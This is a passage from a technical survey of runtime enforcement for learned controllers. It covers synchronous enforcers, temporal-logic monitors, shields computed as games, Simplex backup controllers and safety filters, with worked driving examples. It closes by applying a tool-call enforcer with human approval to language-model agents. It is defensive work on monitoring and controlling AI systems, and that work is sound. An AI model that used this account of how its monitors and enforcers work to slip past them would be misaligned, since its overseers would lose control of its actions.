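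Besides soundness and transparency, Pinisetty and colleagues place three requirements on the enforcer. It must return exactly one event for each event it receives, so it cannot delay, add or drop any. It cannot take back an event it has released. It must also finalize the inputs before it sees the outputs, since the program processes them in that order.

Pinisetty and colleagues also use a stricter version of transparency, which applies at every tick. If the next event is acceptable after what the enforcer has already released, the enforcer must pass it on unchanged. If transparency only protected fully compliant runs, the enforcer could alter any event after the first violation. A learned driver needs the stricter version because its harmless actions should still go through unchanged after it has proposed a dangerous one.

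They implemented the method for SCCharts, a language for safety-critical systems, and measured it on an embedded 1 GHz processor. Enforcement increased the running time by 12 to 39 per cent, depending on the program. The largest test paired a pacemaker with a simulated heart that sent faulty signals. The enforcer prevented signals for the heart's upper and lower chambers from occurring together in either the pacemaker's inputs or its outputs, and raised the mean running time from 9.2 to 10.3 microseconds. The highway enforcer added about 30 milliseconds per decision, more than 10,000 times as much as the pacemaker enforcer. However, it had to send a web request and calculate with real numbers, while the SCCharts enforcers only compared signals that are either present or absent.

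### States with no way out

Since a synchronous enforcer must always release something, it fails if it reaches a state where every possible event breaks the rule. Pinisetty and colleagues proved that such an enforcer exists exactly when the rule has no dead ends:

```
for every non-violating state q, some event (x, y)
   leads from q to another non-violating state
```

An algorithm can sometimes repair a rule that has dead ends. It treats each dead end as a violation, which may turn earlier states into dead ends, and repeats until none remain. If the starting state becomes a dead end, the rule cannot be repaired.

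The online model checker for the highway ran into such dead ends with its 2-second rule. For the rule "never collide", working backwards from the dead ends removes every state in which the ego car can no longer stop. The remaining states are those that meet the stopping condition from the proof by Prebet and colleagues.

The condition of Pinisetty and colleagues is too weak for driving, however. It requires only one acceptable pair of input and output, because their enforcer can edit both. A highway enforcer can change what the agent sees, but it cannot stop the car ahead from braking. A state is therefore safe only if the enforcer has an acceptable output for every input that traffic could produce. Könighofer and colleagues describe this kind of enforcement as a game against the environment, which requires knowing what the environment can do. The shields in the next section are based on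 this idea.

The medical framework of Bonfanti and colleagues (2025) checks for dead ends only at run time, through its enforceability condition, so engineers learn about a dead end after the system reaches it.

### Choosing between controllers within a tick

Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, extended the tick-based approach to neural networks. Their example is F1/10, a toy racing car. A network that other researchers had already verified steers it around a track without hitting the walls, but its training did not include pedestrians or other cars. Pearce and colleagues kept the network and added further controllers, in three groups:

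- Normal driving uses the steering network at full throttle.
- Cautious driving uses the same network with a controller that keeps a distance from the car ahead.
- Stopping uses a simple swerving rule and a braking controller.

Each group has its own policy, a small automaton with timers that determines when the group may drive. Normal driving becomes unavailable when the laser scanner detects anything within 1.2 units ahead. It returns only after six consecutive readings above 1.2, so a single faulty reading cannot switch the car back to full speed. The policy for cautious driving also checks the controller's output and rejects the group if the proposed acceleration would not avoid the obstacle.

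The policies for normal driving and for stopping apply under exactly opposite conditions, so one group is always available and the car never reaches a state in which every policy forbids driving. This guarantees a choice of controller but not a safe outcome, because a pedestrian can still step out within the car's braking distance.

### Is the highway enforcer transparent?

Transparency depends on the rule. One highway rule is that the ego car must still be able to stop behind the car in front. The table applies it to the single-lane Faster model, with the same speeds, rates and one-second decisions as in the earlier example.

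| Agent's proposal | Gap | Enforcer's output | Would the proposal have kept the car able to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASTER | 80 m | SLOWER | No |
| IDLE | 70 m | SLOWER | Yes |
| IDLE | 100 m | IDLE | Yes |
| IDLE | 160 m | FASTER | Yes |
| SLOWER | 160 m | FASTER | Yes |

Only the first of these corrections is necessary. Prebet and colleagues proved that the Go safe rule is stricter than necessary at 70 metres. The corrections in the last two rows direct the car's driving as well as keeping it safe. The Go fast rule replaces a safe, slow action with a fast one, and the KeepRight model moves a car that is in no danger into the right lane.

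One can defend these rules by widening the property. If it includes "accelerate whenever there is ample room", an agent that idles at 160 metres violates it, so the override is transparent. Bombarda and colleagues had a reason to want the agent to accelerate, since the base agent tended to slow to a halt. But the wider property combines a safety limit with a preference about speed, and that preference nearly doubled the enforcer's overrides of the base agent at 1 Hz.

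Combining the rules also adds a risk, because the Go fast rule can make the enforcer order a cautious agent to accelerate. An enforcer that only replaces dangerous actions with braking can't do this, though a fault in its input can make it brake needlessly or fail to intervene. On a real road, if the sensors missed a nearer car and the agent slowed down because of some other cue, the enforcer would overrule the agent's better decision. Engineers who want both rules could let only the safety rule override the agent, and apply the speed rule when the agent has stopped without cause.

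### Verdicts from linear temporal logic

Temporal logic is the other common way to state rules about runs. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines facts about single states with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Bombarda and colleagues first wrote the properties of their model in LTL. A tool can translate an LTL formula into an automaton that reads one observation at a time. The usual monitor returns true if every continuation of the run would satisfy the formula, false if none would, and unknown otherwise.

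Falcone and colleagues found these three verdicts too coarse. Their example has the form "either p is always true or q is eventually true". Let p mean that the gap is safe and q that the system has alerted the driver. The automaton needs three states:

- The gap has always been safe, and the system has given no alert.
- The gap has been unsafe at some point, and the system has given no alert.
- The system has given an alert.

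The monitor returns true in the alert state, since nothing later can undo an alert. In the other two states it returns unknown, because an alert might still come. So a drive with a perfect record gets the same verdict as a drive with an unsafe gap and no alert. Falcone and colleagues prefer a four-verdict version, which splits unknown into "currently true" and "currently false", depending on whether the formula would hold if the run ended now. They showed that four verdicts are enough to separate good from bad finite runs for every property expressible in LTL.

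The rule "eventually acknowledge every request" can be enforced even though a monitor with three verdicts can never decide it. The monitor always returns "unknown" because any request might still be acknowledged and any run might still end with an unacknowledged one. An enforcer that can hold back events can uphold the rule by releasing each request only together with its acknowledgement.

LTL monitors are useful even when a proof fails. The model checker nuXmv could not prove the LTL statements about the highway model, but a monitor could check the same statements during every drive by looking at only the current state and the next one. If it found no violations, that would be evidence only about those drives.

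### Margins from signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to measured quantities and adds time limits, as in "eventually within 3 seconds". An STL monitor can return a score, often called the robustness, that measures how far the run is from breaking the rule. For a simple condition such as "the margin is at least 0", the score is the margin itself. "Always" takes the lowest score over the period, and "eventually" takes the highest. A positive score means the run satisfies the rule, and a negative score means it does not.

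Suppose a car's margin, its gap minus its safe distance, is sampled once a second as +10, +4, −3, −1 and +2 metres. The table compares the rule "the margin is always at least 0" with two weaker rules that allow a short lapse.

| Second | Margin | "Always at least 0", LTL | "Always at least 0", STL score so far | "Always eventually restored", four verdicts | Best margin within the next 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
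| 0 | +10 | Unknown | +10 | Currently true | +10 |
| 1 | +4 | Unknown | +4 | Currently true | +4 |
| 2 | −3 | False | −3 | Currently false | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | False | −3 | Currently false | +2 |
| 4 | +2 | False | −3 | Currently true | +2 |

The rule "always at least 0" scores −3, the lowest margin. The rule "restored within 3 seconds" scores +2, the lowest value in the last column, because each lapse ended in time and the margin recovered to 2 metres. Samples after second 4 could only raise the values in that column, though a later lapse could still break the rule.

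The score can warn of an approaching violation, which an LTL verdict does not. Between seconds 0 and 1, the LTL verdict stays at unknown while the margin falls from 10 metres to 4. An enforcer that intervened whenever the score dropped below 5 would act one second before the violation. But the score under "always" doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts, so a margin of −3 gets the same score whether it lasts a second or a minute. Scores in different units also need scaling before a monitor can combine them, since 2 metres of distance and 2 metres per second of speed are not equally dangerous.

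A more serious difficulty is choosing a rule that the enforcer can keep. In the worst case from the induction argument, with the RSS distance as the safe distance, the front car brakes hard for one second while the ego car accelerates. The ego car is then 75 metres short of the RSS distance, and if both cars brake for three more seconds, it is still 45 metres short. The rule "restored within 3 seconds" would score −45, although the enforcer responded correctly and the cars never touch. The time limit makes the rule a safety property, but whether the ego car can keep it depends on the front car. If the engineer measures the margin against the stopping gap instead, the lowest score in this scenario is 0, so the rule only just holds.

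### Rules about many objects, and streams of numbers

LTL formulas refer to a fixed set of facts, such as "the gap is safe". First-order temporal logic adds variables and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", so an engineer can write "for every vehicle that was ahead in our lane a second ago, the observation still contains it, or it has changed lanes or left our range". A monitor for this rule would detect cars that drop out of the observation, provided that the observation identified each vehicle. It would not detect a car that had never been observed, such as the one that the agent hit in the only crash under the Asmeta enforcer. The drawback of the extra expressiveness is that the monitor must store every object that a rule may refer to.

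Macharski, of the Wilhelm Büchner Hochschule, proposes such a monitor for computer access control. A machine-learning model estimates how risky a request is, and the monitor enforces rules about the estimates in a first-order logic with time limits. The monitor treats the estimates as facts and does not attempt to verify the model. Macharski notes that if an attacker manipulates the model into giving a falsely low estimate, the monitor will still apply its rules correctly, but to the wrong estimate.

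Stream languages take a more direct approach. The engineer writes equations that compute new sequences of values, called streams, from the incoming ones. In simplified notation, a monitor for the car's margin could be:

```
margin := gap − safe_distance
worst  := min(margin, previous worst)
late   := if margin < 0 then previous late + 1 else 0
alarm  := late > 3
```

On the trace above, late takes the values 0, 0, 1, 2 and 0, so the alarm stays off. If the margin had remained negative until second 5, late would have reached 4 and triggered the alarm exactly three seconds after the lapse began.

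These equations resemble an abstract state machine (ASM). The stream `margin` works like a derived function, and the stream `late` like a controlled function that carries a count from one step to the next. But each stream has only one equation, so two rules can never assign it different values. The engineer has to settle every conflict inside that equation, whereas an ASM lets several rules write to the same output and needs a check that they agree.

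### Generated monitors and written corrections

A tool can generate a temporal-logic monitor from the property, which is a practical advantage over an ASM. An engineer who writes "the margin is always at least 0" doesn't have to write the checking code, and so can't make a mistake in it. Falcone and colleagues describe a method that turns the same description of a property into either a monitor or an enforcer.

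However, a property only separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones, and usually leaves several acceptable corrections. When the highway agent proposes FASTER at a gap of 70 metres, both IDLE and SLOWER would keep the car able to stop. The enforcer of Pinisetty and colleagues picks one of the permitted events at random, though they suggest making the random choices in advance and storing them in a table to make it predictable. Passengers would notice if the car kept switching between IDLE and SLOWER. The medical cases need more judgement. When a patient takes a pill late, moving the next dose and skipping it might both keep the two medicines far enough apart, but the doctor has a view on which is better.

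An ASM makes the correction explicit, so people can read and dispute it. But someone has to write the rules by hand and then show that they uphold the property. Pinisetty and colleagues call the test for dead ends in a finite automaton straightforward. The highway ASM, which uses real numbers, needed more effort, as the failed LTL proofs showed.

Running an ASM through a general simulator is also slower than running generated code, as the comparison of CoMA with JavaMOP showed.

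The ModelPlex monitor of Prebet and colleagues falls between these approaches, because a tool derived its run-time check from a proof that people guided by hand. The check excludes dead ends, which a monitor generated only from the rule "never collide" would not. The network's own ranking of the permitted actions determines which action replaces a rejected one.

An engineer can also combine an ASM with a monitor generated from the LTL statements. The ASM chooses the corrections, and the monitor checks each output against the LTL statements. This would expose an error in the ASM's rules or in the simulator that runs them, because the two programs share no code. Both would still use the same observation, so neither would detect a car missing from it.

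## How do shields, backup controllers and safety filters differ?

An enforcer for a moving car needs a safe response to anything the traffic may do next. Engineers can write the responses by hand, as in the Asmeta models, or have a tool compute a shield from a safety rule and a model of the environment. They can also keep a simple, trusted backup controller ready to take over, or install a safety filter, which changes the learned controller's command as little as possible.

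### Computing a shield as a game

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shield synthesis as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment then chooses any outcome that the model allows. The agent loses if the system ever reaches an unsafe state. Treating the environment as an opponent accounts for every outcome the model allows, even though real environments such as traffic are not usually hostile.

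A state is dangerous if the environment can move the system from there into an unsafe state whatever the agent does. To find these states, an algorithm first marks the unsafe states and then works backwards. In each round, it marks every state from which the environment can move the system into a marked state, whichever action the agent takes. It stops when a round marks no new states. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes stay in this region.

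As a small example, suppose the gap to the car in front is measured in cells, and the closing speed c is the number of cells the ego car gains on it per step. This speed ranges from −1, when the ego car is falling back, to 2. In each step, the agent changes c by −1, 0 or +1 within this range. The gap then shrinks by the new c, and the environment may shrink it by one more cell, for instance because the car in front slows slightly. A gap below 1 is a crash.

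Reducing c is always the agent's best defence, so the algorithm's rounds come down to what happens when it brakes:

1. At c = 2, braking to 1 can cost two cells, so gaps of 1 and 2 are dangerous. At c = 1, braking to 0 can cost one cell, so a gap of 1 is dangerous.
2. At c = 2 and a gap of 3, braking can lead to c = 1 and a gap of 1, which round 1 marked. This state is dangerous too.
3. No other state leads unavoidably to a marked one, so the algorithm stops.

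The safe region therefore contains gaps of at least 1 for c up to 0, at least 2 for c = 1, and at least 4 for c = 2. For each action, the shield checks whether the gap after the worst outcome is still in this region. At a new speed of 2, the ego car can lose three cells of gap and must have four left, so it needs a gap of 7. The table compares the shield with a check for a crash in the next step only.

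| New closing speed | Smallest gap that passes a one-step check | Smallest gap at which the shield allows it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |

Suppose the gap is 4, c is 1 and the agent wants to accelerate. Accelerating would reduce the gap to 2 or 1, which passes the one-step check. But the ego car would then be at c = 2 and could only brake to 1. It would certainly crash if the gap were 1, and would also crash from a gap of 2 if the environment took another cell. The shield therefore forbids accelerating and allows the agent only to keep c at 1 or brake to 0.

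The next table follows an agent that always proposes the highest speed it can reach, while the environment takes a cell in every step.

| Step | Gap before | c before | Proposed c | Executed c | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The shield does nothing until step 3, the last step at which braking still works. The car then stays one cell behind the other car for as long as the environment keeps taking cells.

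The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the size of the game, but the game grows very quickly as it tracks more details. With gaps of up to 40 cells, the example has 160 states. Tracking four cars, each with its own gap and closing speed, takes about 655 million, and adding one of three lanes for each car brings the total to about 53 billion. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods handle billions of states. Engineers can shrink the model by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the destination. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes another approach, splitting the model into connected parts so that a computer can work on them in parallel.

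A shield computed in advance also has to store whether it allows each action in every reachable state. Alternatively, a shield can analyse only the next few decisions while the system runs. Könighofer and colleagues noted in their 2022 survey that their own method of this kind has no upper limit on its computing time. The method suits a system that can pause while the shield works.

### Limits on acceleration and jerk

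The shield in the example prevents crashes but allows abrupt driving. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, compute shields that also limit speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Their model stores only positions, so speed is the difference between two successive positions, acceleration is the difference between two successive speeds, and jerk is the difference between two successive accelerations. If a car is at positions 0, 3, 6 and 7 in four successive steps, its speeds are 3, 3 and 1, its accelerations are 0 and −2, and its jerk is −2.

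A limit on jerk concerns four successive positions, and in general a limit on the k-th difference concerns k + 1. A shield can enforce such a limit by playing the game on sequences of positions instead of single ones. Cano and colleagues prove that sequences of k past positions are enough, because the shield already examines the next position, which completes the k + 1. They also prove that for some rules a shorter memory does not work.

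Their fastest method usually adds the limits one at a time. It first finds the positions from which the car can avoid a wall, then examines only speeds that lead to those positions, and finally only accelerations that lead to those speeds. If the car cannot stay safe under the simpler limits, adding another will not help, so the method can discard the sequence. All three methods produce the same shield, which forbids no more than the limits require.

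Cano and colleagues timed the methods on a laptop, with a 60-second limit, using a car that moves across a grid towards a wall. In the cases below, the environment can push the car one cell off its commanded movement in each direction.

| Grid | Number of limits | Sequences of k + 1 positions | Sequences of k positions | One limit at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 40 | 3 | 39.7 s | 1.9 s | 1.4 s |
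| 20 × 20 | 5 | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.5 s |
| 470 × 120 | 4 | Over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s |
| 540 × 120 | 4 | Over 60 s | Over 60 s | 24.3 s |
| 540 × 120, faster car, looser limits | 4 | Over 60 s | Over 60 s | Over 60 s |

Tight limits make these shields easier to compute. On the 470 × 120 grid, the gradual method discarded about 90 per cent of the candidates before examining the later limits, and needed 956 megabytes of memory instead of 2,465. In the last row it could discard none, so it had no advantage.

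In simulated drives, shields with more limits kept the car away from high speeds and sharp turns, and the drives took longer. A limit on jerk could also prevent the constant alternation between FASTER and SLOWER that the Asmeta enforcer produced with the adversarial agent. The grid is much simpler than a road, though, and Cano and colleagues leave open how a shield for a grid affects a car that moves continuously.

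### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, as the ProB shields do. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe, as the Asmeta enforcer does. Both can use the same winning region. In the example at a gap of 4 and c = 1, a pre-shield lets the agent choose between holding its speed and braking. With a post-shield, the designer decides in advance which of the two replaces accelerating, unless the agent supplies a ranking.

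The difference matters more during training. An agent learns by trying actions, including dangerous ones, and a shield can prevent the resulting accidents. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have versions that do, including deep Q-learning, which was used to train the supplied highway agents.

Post-shielding works with any algorithm, but it can teach the agent to prefer actions the shield blocked. Suppose the agent proposes accelerating, the shield brakes instead, and the agent receives a reward for keeping its distance. If the algorithm credits this reward to accelerating, the agent learns to accelerate. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield chose, as does *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

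This remedy can leave a network unable to act safely without its shield. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum in two ways. In one version, a trusted controller replaced each unsafe action, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own unsafe proposal, which was heavily penalized but never carried out. They trained each version for a million steps with two learning algorithms and tested it from 1,000 random starting positions. The networks that had learned from replacements proposed an unsafe action in every test run, while those that had learned from penalties never did. The pendulum is a simple task, but the explanation is general. An agent keeps making unsafe proposals if it never learns what is wrong with them.

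Shields can also speed up learning. Könighofer and colleagues trained an agent to deliver packages by drone while a second drone was in the air, using a pre-shield computed on the assumption that the second drone was trying to collide. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time, because avoiding the other drone was the hard part. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but a high reward is weak evidence of safety. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes a tool that generates the model for the user, reports that an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

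Könighofer and colleagues warn that the opposite effect is also possible, since experience of unsafe states can help an agent understand its task. After training, a post-shield that waits until an action is about to become unsafe can also make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### Shields that accept some risk

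The worst-case view is sometimes too strict. If the environment in the car-following example could occasionally take two cells from the gap in a step, even a car falling back at full speed would lose a cell in that step. An opponent could repeat the move until the cars touched, so every state would be dangerous and no shield would exist, however rare the move was in practice.

A probabilistic shield uses a Markov decision process, a model that assigns a probability to each outcome of an action. The shield allows an action if the agent could still keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps at or below a threshold ε. The shield looks only h steps ahead because an event with a small, constant probability per step is almost certain to happen in a long enough run.

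Könighofer and colleagues tested shields on a drone that flies between buildings while the wind has a 5 per cent chance of displacing it in each step. They used a horizon of 20 steps and risk thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 per cent. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest route. With thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent, it still flew between the buildings but slightly further from the walls, and it learned faster and received more reward than without a shield. With a threshold of zero, it took a long detour and received less reward.

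However, the threshold does not limit the total risk of a run. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent chooses at each of four steps between a harmless action A and an action B that has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a bad state. The total risk must not exceed 10 per cent, so the agent may take B only once. But the shield allows B at every step, because the agent could still choose A from then on. An agent that takes B all four times reaches the bad state with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

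A shield that adds up the risk already taken would stop this agent after its first B. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that such shields cannot have all the good properties of worst-case shields. Their proof uses a small example, adapted here to a car. A fair coin decides which of two roads the car takes, and each road has a safe action and an action that always causes a crash. The rule allows a crash probability of up to 50 per cent. An agent that takes the crash action only on the left road obeys the rule, and so does one that takes it only on the right. A shield that leaves both agents alone must allow the crash action on either road, so it also allows an agent that takes it on both and always crashes.

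The shield can observe only the road the car is on, but the rule concerns both roads. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on the other road. It never interferes with a safe agent, but it also fails to stop an agent that is reckless on both roads. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other road. It guarantees that the rule is followed, but in the experiments of Heck and colleagues it was no more permissive than a worst-case shield.

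The proposed compromise is a shield that allows recklessness on one road and forbids it on the other. The method builds such a shield from records of what the agent has tried. It allows a new action only after checking that the whole shield still obeys the rule, and only from the next run onwards, because changing the shield during a run would break the guarantee. The shield becomes more permissive with more records, but it may need very many.

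All these shields need the correct probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield that estimates them from data and updates as more data arrive. Safety then conflicts with learning, because the agent can't collect data about an action the shield blocks. Könighofer and colleagues add that a learning algorithm keeps its usual guarantee of finding a good policy only if the shield's corrections stay fixed.

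### Switching to a trusted controller

With the Simplex architecture, which Sha and others designed for testing and updating controllers safely, engineers don't have to analyse the learned controller's safety. They verify only a simple backup controller and a decision module, which lets the learned controller act as long as the backup could still take over safely. The states in which it could do so form the backup's recoverable region. Phan and colleagues give the example of a rover whose backup brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so the backup can take over safely whenever the nearest obstacle is further away than that. The decision module switches to the backup if the learned controller's next action would take the rover out of the recoverable region within one time step.

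A recoverable region is defined for one particular backup, so it can be smaller than a shield's winning region, which covers every possible strategy. In the car-following example, a backup that always brakes is safe in the whole winning region. A backup that only matches the front car's speed is never safe, because the environment can shorten the gap by one cell in every step until the cars touch.

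In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. Neural Simplex, the 2019 design by Phan and colleagues, returns control to the network either when a simulation shows that the network would not trigger another switch in the near future, or when the system is far enough from the switching boundary. Both conditions are stricter than requiring only that the network's next action be safe, and this prevents rapid switching back and forth. In the car-following example, a gap of 7 would be a suitable point to hand back control, because every speed is allowed from there.

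The network also retrains while the backup controller is in control. At each step the network proposes an action, which is simulated but not executed. It learns from the simulated result, with a penalty if the action was unsafe. The aim is for the network to resume control without repeating its mistake. Phan and colleagues tested the design on a rover among obstacles and on an artificial pancreas, both continuous systems that finite games do not cover.

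More recent work has concentrated on the switching rule, which engineers have to design for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out. If they underestimate the recoverable region, the backup takes over too early and too often. Calculating the region precisely while the system runs can take too long. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues compute many regions before deployment, each for a narrow range of conditions. While the system runs, the decision module combines those that fit the current situation. It can also choose among several backups, for example to recover faster.

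They tested this on a wheeled robot that follows a path under the control of a network trained to imitate another controller. The robot stayed within its safety limits even when they injected faults, first in simulation and then on real hardware. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands. The Asmeta enforcer needed about 30 milliseconds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex arrangement as the final safeguard for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models.

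### Adjusting a continuous command

Switching from one controller to another can cause a jolt. Blending avoids this by mixing the two controllers' commands, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. But a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight at it. Jäger and colleagues consider blending hard to verify for this reason.

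A safety filter instead looks for the permitted command closest to the proposed one. The shield of Stolz and colleagues, which kept a vehicle away from circular obstacles, worked this way. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In each control cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

```
choose the command u that minimises  |u − u_proposed|²
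subject to                           dh/dt ≥ −α·h
```

The constraint limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as the system approaches the boundary. At h = 0, h may not fall any further. The constant α sets how early the filter begins to act.

On the highway, h could be the gap minus the stopping gap. The stopping gap was 27.5 metres in the earlier example, with the ego car at 30 metres per second, the front car at 25, and all rates at 5 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes as hard as it can and α is 1 per second, the constraint limits the ego car's acceleration to at most 5·(h/30 − 1).

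| Gap | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5 m | 60 m | +5 m/s² |
| 57.5 m | 30 m | 0 |
| 42.5 m | 15 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 27.5 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

At 42.5 metres, the filter changes the network's proposed acceleration to −2.5 if it is +5, but leaves it alone if it is −3. The Asmeta rule, by contrast, responds the same way whenever the gap is too small.

The calculation assumes that the filter adjusts its output continuously. If it made one decision per second, a car that accelerated from a gap of 87.5 metres while the front car braked would end up with a gap 5 metres shorter than it needs to stop safely. The RSS distance for one-second decisions is 92.5 metres, which includes those 5 metres.

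Jäger and colleagues list several weaknesses of these filters. Small fluctuations near the boundary can switch the constraint on and off rapidly, which wears out motors and brakes. The optimisation may take too long when the dynamics are complicated, and it may have no solution when constraints conflict. The hardest part is often finding a suitable h, because the system must always be able to satisfy the constraint with the force available. The braking example avoids this problem, since full braking always satisfies its constraint. Könighofer and colleagues noted in 2022 that restricting h to an affine formula makes it easy to compute but makes the filter overly cautious.

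### Compared with hand-written rules

The Asmeta highway models need the least preparation of all these methods, because they contain no description of motion.

| Method | Model it needs | Main cost as the problem grows | Interference | Changing the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case shield | Every safety-relevant state and outcome | The number of states multiplies with each new car or quantity | Only when an action could lead to an unavoidable violation | Edit the specification and recompute |
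| Probabilistic shield | The same, with probabilities | The same, and the horizon adds to it | Depends on the threshold | Set a new threshold or new probabilities and recompute |
| Simplex | The system's behaviour under the backup | Computing the recoverable region | The backup takes over completely, often for some time | A new backup needs a new region |
| Safety filter | Equations of motion and a barrier function | Finding the barrier function, then solving a problem in every cycle | The smallest change that satisfies the constraint | A new limit needs a new barrier function |
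| ASM rules on the highway | Formulas for distances and lanes | Writing the rules and checking them for conflicts | Whatever the author writes, including unnecessary corrections | Edit the text, then check it again |

Hand-written rules are easiest to read, especially when they express norms rather than distances. For example, whether a care robot should open the curtains can't be computed from physics. A shield's table of permitted actions may have millions of entries without explanations.

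A tool can also produce a short program instead of a table. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, compute shields that fit into a few lines. Their example for a quadcopter first calculates a safe command from the attitude angle η and the angular velocity ω:

```
safe := −0.48·η − 1.29·ω
if |proposed − safe| > 0.59 then return safe
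else return proposed
```

An earlier method produced a polynomial with 15 terms for the same drone. Across eight control systems, the short programs corrected every unsafe command. They took 2.2 times less time, used 3.9 times less memory and intervened 1.5 times less often on average. They are easy to read but hard to understand, because nothing in them explains the numbers 0.48, 1.29 and 0.59. An engineer who wants to change the safety limit has to run the tool again.

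Synthesis and hand-written rules also work together. An engineer could copy the smallest gaps from the car-following example into an ASM as a function minGap, with the values 1, 2, 4 and 7 for closing speeds from −1 to 2:

```
if gap < minGap(proposedSpeed) then
   outSpeed := max(speed − 1, −1)
else
   outSpeed := proposedSpeed
endif
```

This rule is as readable as the highway rules, and it intervenes only when the agent's action is unsafe. It sometimes brakes when holding the speed would be enough, but another guard could correct this. Since the example has finitely many states, Asmeta's standard model checker could verify that the gap never falls below 1, provided the engineer includes the cars' motion in the model. That would give a proof about collisions, which the highway models lack. The four numbers are correct only for an environment that takes at most one cell per step. If that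 assumption changes, the engineer has to recompute them, because the rule would keep running with the old ones.

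## Can the same method govern language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file, sending an email or booking a flight. At each step, a large language model writes a tool call with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result, often as text. The model is thus a learned controller whose actions are tool calls, and an enforcer can sit between the model and its tools. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes an enforcer that treats each call as a proposed change of state, which a separate program admits only if a formal policy allows it.

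### What carries over from the highway

The enforcer can check a guard before each call, as the highway enforcer does before each driving action. It can keep its own record of what has happened, so a rule still applies even if the model loses track of its instructions. It can also prescribe a correction, such as changing a forbidden business-class booking to economy.

Enforcing rules on language-model agents is easier than on self-driving cars in one respect, because leaving an email unsent does no harm. The enforcer can usually withhold a tool call and ask a person before it takes effect.

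Other parts of the method have no counterpart for language-model agents. The RSS distance comes from the physics of braking, but no comparable equations predict what happens after an agent forwards a document. The highway agent has five actions, whereas a tool call can contain any text, and a tool that runs program code allows almost any action. The highway guards compare numbers, while office rules use words such as "confidential" and "urgent", and someone has to decide whether they apply.

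### One rule, four tool calls

Suppose a company has this rule: after the agent has read a confidential file, it may send no message outside the company unless a person approves. This is Schneider's automaton for a program that reads a file, with an exception added. It needs two states, which an ASM can store in a controlled function, confidentialRead, that starts as false:

```
if sendsOutside(call) and confidentialRead and not approved(call) then
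   outCall := ASK_PERSON
else
   par
      outCall := call
      if readsConfidential(call) then
         confidentialRead := true
      endif
   endpar
endif
```

The function `sendsOutside` compares the recipient's address with the company's own, and `readsConfidential` looks up the file's label. The function `approved` is monitored. A person sets it through an interface that the agent cannot use, and each approval applies to one recipient and one text.

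| Call | What the agent proposes | confidentialRead before | Approval | What happens | confidentialRead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email a client to confirm a meeting | False | None | The email goes out | False |
| 2 | Read the salary file | False | None | The agent gets the file | True |
| 3 | Email the client a project summary | True | None | The enforcer withholds the email and asks a person | True |
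| 4 | Send the same summary again | True | Given for this email | The email goes out | True |

Calls 1 and 3 use the same tool and the same recipient, so a filter that checked only those would have to treat them alike. If the agent changed the summary after the approval, the enforcer would require a new approval. The rule as written lets the agent send the approved email repeatedly. An extra update that clears the approval after use could prevent this. The state never returns to false during the session, because the salary figures remain in the text the model works from.

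After call 2, the rule requires approval even for an email confirming a meeting. A narrower rule, "no email may contain confidential information", would interrupt people less often, but the enforcer would have to interpret the email's text. The broader rule protects only the routes that sendsOutside covers, so an engineer has to include file uploads, calendar invitations and any code that can open a network connection.

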